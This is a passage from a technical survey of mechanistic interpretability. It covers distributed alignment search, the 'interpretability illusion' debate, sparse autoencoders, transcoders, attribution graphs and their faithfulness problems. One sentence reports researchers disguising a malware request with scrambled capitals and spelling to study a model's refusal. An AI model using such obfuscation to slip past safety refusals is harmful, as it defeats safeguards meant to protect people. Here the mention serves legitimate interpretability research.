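### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that these directions are facts about the network's geometry that interpretability methods ought to discover, not illusions. Their main objection is that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the toy network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the number. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output 2h₂ + h₃. A swap along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5.

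That figure depends on the length of the remainder. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the remainder to length 1 would make the drop even larger, but in this network rescaling removes the drop, and the output is 5 again. Rescaling also removes the drop for the suspect direction. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ only 20%. The test can't identify the right direction in this network with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues have a point, even though their calculation doesn't hold in general.

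Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 small weak. The direction in the MLP block made the model choose the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of nearly 50% in the logit difference is significant for one component, because three such components could flip the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that a large percentage change can be tiny in absolute terms. If the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half and the answer stays the same. The warning is fair in general, but the average logit difference in these experiments is about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall is substantial.

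The experiment on facts is easier to criticise. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer and would probably fail on any other facts.

Patching the whole MLP block gives the strongest evidence about faithfulness, because the result doesn't depend on the disputed test. Replacing every neuron's value with its value from a sentence with the names in the other order does not push the model towards the wrong name at all. So the block did not carry the position signal to the output in the ordinary run, and an explanation of that run that cites a direction in the block is false.

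Wu and colleagues also used DAS to test how many heads carry the position signal. A direction in the output of one layer's attention block reached an interchange accuracy of about 48%. A direction in any single head of that layer scored 0%, and the two heads that Wang and colleagues identified as S-inhibition heads together scored less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads carry the signal jointly. But interchange accuracy counts only changed answers, so a head could shift the logit difference considerably and still score 0%.

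### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show what this implies. If one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole:

effect of the whole ≈ effect of the part + effect of the rest.

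If swapping the whole activation changes the logit difference by 4 and swapping one direction changes it by 12, swapping the rest must change it by about −8. The direction's effect may be larger only because the search left out everything that offsets it, so the larger effect doesn't show that the direction isolates the feature especially well.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually trains its directions to make the desired answer as probable as possible, which rewards directions that have a larger effect than the whole state. For movie reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction in the last state before the output had three times the effect of the whole state. In six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, training for the same effect as the whole state instead of the largest possible effect. Across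 fourteen models, this brought the learned effect close to that of the whole state. They recommend always reporting the effect of the whole activation for comparison. By this standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept is somewhat inflated, although their other evidence for it is unaffected.

### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS allows only rotations, so it can find only features that lie along straight directions. Some features may have a more complicated form, and the theory of causal abstraction doesn't rule this out. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if one allows any reversible re-description of the activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

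1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

In outline, the second assumption lets a sufficiently complicated map compute the input from the activations, and from the input the value of any variable the algorithm might use. The third ensures that after any swap, the map can set the activations to values that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm, almost regardless of what the network computes.

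Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. They trained flexible maps between Pythia language models and a simple IOI algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Interchange accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

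This result also limits Clark's reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon. If any re-description is allowed, one can find a discrete state for almost any variable in almost any network, so finding one is uninformative. Clark therefore needs to restrict which re-descriptions are allowed and justify that restriction. Sutter and colleagues feel that the behaviour of linear maps favours linear features, but say they cannot justify this formally.

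Restricting the maps to rotations is not a complete safeguard. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights, it could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Testing on new cases helps, as the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues scored poorly on IOI when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues, by contrast, evaluated their directions in GPT-2 small on new names, objects, places and templates, so memorised examples do not explain the dormant pathway they found there.

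### Neurons before and after the output matrix

How poorly neurons serve as units of explanation depends on which activations are counted as neurons. When comparing neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, researchers have often used the entries of an MLP block's output instead of the actual neurons between its two matrices. Arora and colleagues built circuits from each for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Using integrated gradients for scoring, they found that circuits of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries.

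They attribute this to the neurons forming a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to align with them. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before applying it and rotating them back afterwards changes the result. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 90 degrees gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The output entries go straight into the residual stream, where no such function acts on each entry separately.

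Switching the scoring method to RelP removed most of the remaining difference between neurons and sparse autoencoder features. It also produced the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier, which had near-perfect recovery and completeness scores. A circuit that small would likely score much worse if the information were spread evenly over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The 200 neurons need not each stand for one thing. The task requires only one distinction, whether the subject is singular or plural, and 200 neurons is a lot for that. Even in a small circuit, the neurons may also do other things. In the two-neuron example, {neuron 2} was sufficient on its own even though the neuron helped to store two features.

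Arora and colleagues give more direct evidence about single neurons in a case study where they asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method identified 257 neurons. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Steering the "state" group never changed the top answer, so its label has less support.

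Arora and colleagues then scaled one "say a capital" neuron up and down on 50 similar questions. For most of them, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Some neurons evidently have a role one can describe in a phrase. But these are the clearest 23 of 257, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

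### Populations of attention heads

Attention heads can also share a function. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. The prompt shows sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. They measured the margin, essentially the logit difference between the right label and the wrong one, in nats.

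In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, about 20 "writer" heads add each example's class to the activations at its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about 90 "reader" heads attend to labels whose class matches the sentence's and copy them. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label, which corrects for the readers' bias towards recent examples.

Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had identified were enough by replacing the outputs of all other heads at the final position. By their estimate, 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin. When the replacements came from other prompts, the margin fell from 0.55 to 0.27 nats for one kind of label and from 1.14 to 0.67 for another. Random sets of about the same size lost most or all of it. Both results concern only the last stage of the computation, because all heads still ran normally at earlier positions, where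 the writers operate.

A larger set of 189 heads raised the margins to about 1.44 and 2.40 nats, more than twice those of the intact model, because many of the excluded late heads reduce the margins. If the aim is to describe the model, these scores are no closer to the truth than a score of 60%.

Gao and Gao report populations of heads instead of a minimal set because no single head was necessary. Removing any one head lowered the margin by at most 0.14 nats. Removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads had almost no effect. Removing the 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats.

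This is partly because no head adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When the example classes are reversed, 14 heads account for half of the direct change and 46 account for 80%. A single reader's attention weakly distinguishes the two classes, so some of the information can be found in one head, whereas with the two neurons above it is found only in the pattern across both. But the readers are not just copies of one another. Removing 17 of the 20 lowered the margin by 0.89 nats for one kind of label, and strengthening the remaining three fourfold recovered only about half of this.

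A minimal set may still exist, because any finite set of heads that passes a test contains a subset that would fail if any more heads were removed. Gao and Gao did not search for such a subset, and they note that they never tested whether a head becomes necessary once others are gone. Because so many heads do similar work, there would probably be many such subsets.

Gao and Gao instead describe a population of units by the direction it writes or reads. Many units write, but for each task they all write along one direction, and the sign along that direction gives the example's class. Gao and Gao tested this direction on tasks that the model cannot learn from examples, such as labelling words by whether they have an odd or even number of letters. Adding the direction to the label positions by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%, so the later heads could use the class once it was added.

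## Learned features as the units of explanation

When information lies along directions that match no single neuron or head, an explanation needs a list of those directions. Distributed alignment search finds a direction for a variable that a researcher has already proposed, while sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn many directions without a proposed variable. Researchers then interpret each learned feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

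### Three ways to re-describe activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large list:

a = σ(E x + b), x̂ = D a + b′.

The encoder matrix E and the offset b turn x into feature activations a. The function σ sets most of these to zero, for instance by keeping only the K largest. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction of one learned feature. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible.

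In the example of the two neurons that store three features, the rows of E and the columns of D can be f₁, f₂ and f₃, with offsets of zero and a σ that sets negative numbers to zero. The activations (−0.5, 0.87), which mean little separately, then become the feature activations (0, 1, 0), where only the second feature is active. The decoder turns these back into (−0.5, 0.87).

An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has the same form, except that it reads the input x of an MLP block and predicts the block's output y:

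a = σ(E x + b), ŷ = D a + b′.

Researchers train a separate per-layer transcoder to imitate each block of a model. The transcoder replaces the block's neurons, so earlier features affect later ones through weighted sums, which are easy to trace.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In their design, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

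a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ), ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ.

JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_i‖ · a_i),

where D_i joins all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end, and λ and c are constants. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is a sparsity penalty, and because tanh levels off at 1, it roughly counts the active features.

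Letting features write to many layers makes explanations shorter, because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven consecutive features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how learned features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues make one as follows:

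1. They build a replacement model by swapping the output of every MLP block for the transcoder's reconstruction.
2. They adapt it to the prompt. They run the original model and hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their recorded values. At every layer and position they also add an error term, y − ŷ, for whatever the transcoder missed.
3. They draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from s to t has weight a_s · w, where a_s is the activation of s and w measures how strongly the directions that s writes feed into t, directly or through the frozen attention heads.
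4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes with most of the influence on the output.
5. They group features with similar roles into "supernodes" and label them by hand.
6. They change the features' activations in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the second step, the adapted model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is good.

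For the pruning, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1. If N is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I.

Suppose feature F contributes 3 to the output and feature G contributes −1. Their shares of the influence are based on absolute values, so F has 0.75 and G has 0.25. If F gets 80% of its input from tokens and 20% from error terms, and G gets half from each, then the tokens' share of the influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725, and the error terms have the other 0.275. The tokens' share is called the replacement score. It doesn't distinguish between raising and lowering the output.

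One of their graphs explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Some features carry the approximate size of the sum. Others carry its last digit, which comes from a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The two paths combine to give 95. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

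### How well the graphs did in Anthropic's tests

Ameisen and colleagues evaluated the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million learned features respectively:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which the replacement model's top token matched the original's (18-layer model) | 50% |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Haiku) |
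| Active features per token | 88 (18-layer model), 235 (Haiku) |
| Replacement score on one representative prompt | 0.61, against 0.37 with per-layer transcoders |
| Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Similarity of a change's effects in the adapted and original models, one layer later | About 0.8 (cosine) |

The 50% figure comes from fairly hard prompts, which the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. It measures the replacement model before the researchers add any error terms, so one mistake anywhere can spoil the output.

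The correlation of 0.72 is encouraging, but some of the agreement is automatic. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next one follows from fixed weights, so an intervention is almost bound to confirm it. Indirect effects, where changing one feature should change a second and thereby a third, are the informative cases. Agreement gets worse over longer distances because discrepancies between the two models compound from layer to layer.

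The checks on individual graphs are also coarse. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations to change the output. The comparison with WASD also showed that a high rank in an attribution graph is a poor guide to which features can determine an output on their own.

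A more basic limitation is that the graphs hold attention fixed. Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with three lettered options, and answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show what made the model attend to that option. The interventions cannot fill this gap because they also hold attention fixed. A graph of the sentence about Mary and John would presumably show "Mary" reaching the output, but not the main function of the S-inhibition heads, which is to steer attention away from "John".

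The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when an explanation depends on them. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and explaining why the model makes up an answer requires knowing why these features were inactive.

### Error terms, splitting and absorption

Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace what had led to the refusal.

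Even on simple tasks, error terms can carry information that the model needs. In an experiment on subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B, researchers replaced the SAE error terms at the last word with averages in all but the final two layers, and the recovery score fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 learned features in the later layers raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. Those features evidently depended on something that the SAEs in earlier layers had missed, though the experiment could not identify it.

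Learned features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder had split "say 'during'" into features for different contexts. This is called feature splitting, and larger transcoders split more finely.

In a related problem, absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. The general feature might then stand for "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". An explanation that cites this feature for Chicago but a different one for New York suggests that the model handles the two cities differently, which may not be true.

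Grouping features into supernodes solves some of these problems, but the grouping depends on the researcher's judgement. It also makes prompts harder to compare, since different features in a group may be active on each.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a further distortion in a joint report on replications by several organisations. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of digits. The two accounts may predict the same sums, but the transcoder has "shattered" the helix into pieces. Lindsey and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace because the graph shows how a model computed 57 + 39 but not how it computes x + y.

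### How a transcoder can memorise what the model does not

Splitting makes a description clumsy but not necessarily false. A transcoder can also match a model's outputs using a different mechanism from the model's own. Olah argues that this risk came with the move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only re-describes a vector, so if its features rebuild the vector and make sense, they are one valid description of its contents. A transcoder replaces the step from one vector to another, and different mechanisms can carry out the same step.

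His toy example is a network that takes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

On ordinary random data, a transcoder learns almost exactly these two features per entry. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature for this input, of the form

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, and it correctly outputs p. It is inactive on most other inputs. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three. But the network itself processes p like any other input.

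The difference shows when the input changes slightly. Suppose the first entry falls from 1 to 0.9 and the transcoder's other features stay silent:

| | Output for (1, 1, 1) | Output for (0.9, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | (1, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) |
| Memorised feature | (1, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The transcoder incorrectly represents the second output as depending on the first input. Olah found that such features appear only when the data contain repetition and the training rewards sparsity. Both conditions are common, since web text is very repetitive.

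A transcoder that must match the model's real activations after every layer can go wrong only within a layer. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this requirement.

### Two steps replaced with one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a handmade network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

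e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for g and h with c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs for all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer. Four features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote both the first layer's output and the final answer. Four more features handled the inputs for which the answer is "false".

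A feature like ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) could do this. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, its value is 4 − 3 = 1, and for the other 15 inputs it is 0. Four such features, one for each "true" input, give the right answer for all 16 inputs. Together they form a lookup table. But if someone sets e to 0 after the first layer, the real network's answer drops from 1 to 0, while the table's answer stays the same because none of its features depend on e. The table also fails on some inputs outside the original 16. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network gives i = 1 and the four features give 0. This second failure is the one that matters to people who care about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions.

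The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because extra decoder vectors add little to it. Suppose a feature has activation 1, c is 1 and each decoder vector has length 1. Two features, one per layer, have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. One feature that writes to both layers has a joined decoder vector of length √2 and a penalty of tanh(√2) = 0.89. Even without tanh, the penalty for one feature that writes to n layers is √n, compared with n for n separate features. If training instead limits the number of active features, the extra decoder vectors don't count towards the limit.

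A lookup table for language would need a very large number of features, one for every combination of inputs. A transcoder with millions of features can still hold many entries, because features that are inactive on an input add nothing to the penalty. It is unclear how much of a language model's computation could fit into such a table.

### Signs of shortcuts in language models

For language models, the evidence is indirect because nobody knows their true circuits. The same paper compares the two kinds of transcoder in GPT-2 small. Cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs they built up steadily with depth.

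One would expect this if the cross-layer transcoder skipped steps, but also to some extent if it were faithful, because merging repeated features into the earliest copy shifts contributions towards the earlier layers.

In one case study, Gemma 2 2B, which has memorised the MIT software licence, follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph had one group of features for forms of "sell" and another for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list group was active on 11 of 20 new lists of verbs and on none of 20 control texts, and suppressing it made the model output "selling". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb-list group and mostly connected the answer directly to the first two layers.

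The per-layer graph suggests the model combines general grammar with some memorised detail, while the cross-layer graph suggests pure recall. The intervention supports the first account, since the verb features clearly affect the answer. Still, some of the structure in the per-layer graph might be an artifact of the transcoders, and without a known circuit neither account is certain.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar on the Copenhagen prompt. Features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers in the per-layer graph, but not in the cross-layer graph. If this reinforcement also happens in the model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful there.

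### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy is to train transcoders to match the model's Jacobian, which is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Near p, the Jacobian of the absolute-value network has 1s on the diagonal for the first three entries and 0s elsewhere in that block. The memorised feature fills the whole block with 1s. The extra penalty is

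‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

which one can estimate cheaply by comparing the two matrices' effects on random vectors. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, though some of the others remained slightly off.

A transcoder could match the Jacobian spuriously by learning barely active features with large slopes. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because a good description should leave out weak directions that are by-products of superposition. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong direction for the active feature and nine of these weak ones.

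Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobians of existing per-layer transcoders with those of the MLP blocks. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that copied single neurons, with input and output weights that closely matched the neuron's. The remaining features alone scored about 0.05.

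Those remaining features were also less stable. When the researchers trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, most features in one had no close match in the other. With a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, and nearly half of these were copies of neurons. A list of features that changes so much between runs is weak evidence about which units a model uses.

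Olah's argument partly predicts the low similarity, and a Jacobian captures only the effects of small changes. The other features also have some use. For 75.6% of 1,500 common word pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that was most active on that pair, but they almost never found such a neuron. These features may identify what a text contains better than they describe how the MLP block processes it.

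### Per-layer transcoders and changed penalties

Per-layer transcoders cannot skip a layer, because each has to predict its block's output from that block's input. In the Boolean network, the per-layer version correctly read e, f, g and h in the second layer. However, per-layer transcoders produce longer graphs, in which a missing feature at any layer can break the chain. They can also still memorise repeated data, and in Anthropic's perturbation tests they were about as faithful as cross-layer ones. Circuits of plain neurons avoid the risk of a false replacement, but a reader then has to interpret neurons that respond to several things.

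Another option is to keep cross-layer transcoders and change the penalty. Adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors would make the penalty for writing to n layers grow in proportion to n instead of √n. One experimenter tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers. This was one informal test, but it suggests that how the penalty combines these lengths may not be the whole cause. Letting features write only to the next few layers would rule out long shortcuts, but not short ones like the one in the Boolean network.

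Training the replacement model to match the original's output more closely does not clearly solve the problem either. Lindsey and colleagues describe an attempt on GPT-2 that reduced the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means the error terms' share of the influence grew.

### Decomposing the weights

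Bushnaq and colleagues object to transcoders in general because they describe a network with functions that the network does not contain. It is hard to translate such a description into a change to the model's own weights, or to predict whether it will hold on new kinds of text. This is why they split the weight matrices into simple pieces instead:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where a piece reads the activations along v_c and writes along u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. A remainder term makes up any difference from the original weights.

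As few pieces as possible should matter on each input, and the decomposition should pass the random and adversarial ablation tests described earlier. In the Boolean network, those tests would rule out the shortcut of skipping the second step, because it would require counting the second layer's weights as unimportant, and removing those weights changes the answer from 1 to 0.

An earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, recovered known mechanisms in toy models better than its predecessor. In their small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found less feature splitting than with transcoders, and the pieces were about as easy to interpret. The method also applies to attention, where they found pieces that have a clear role and extend over several heads. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. But the model has only four layers.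 A long enough adversarial search also still broke the decomposition, so it does not fully meet the method's own standard.

### Testing on a model with known units

All these methods would be easier to judge on a language model whose true units were known. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a five-layer model of this kind on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their values at each position, which forces the neurons to specialise. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could predict when that neuron would be active with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

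The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one block, giving both the right number of features and the right number of active ones. For each true neuron, they looked for the learned feature with the most similar output direction:

| | Reconstruction error | Average similarity to the true neurons |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 3.8% | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |

The transcoder did better even when its number of active features was wrong. This is consistent with Olah's point, which was that using a transcoder involves a stronger claim, not that its features are worse. A transcoder has less freedom to choose convenient directions because it must predict the output from the input. But a transcoder with only 1% error still fell well short of the true units, so low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the features are right.

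Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. About 20 of the new neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each original neuron, and each new neuron drew on about 150 originals. One new neuron combined original neurons for body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. This result, from a network that learned from real text, is close to what the superposition hypothesis predicts.

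The comparison of SAEs and transcoders covers one block of a very small model. It does not test cross-layer transcoders, so it does not show how often they would skip steps in a network that learned its own circuits.
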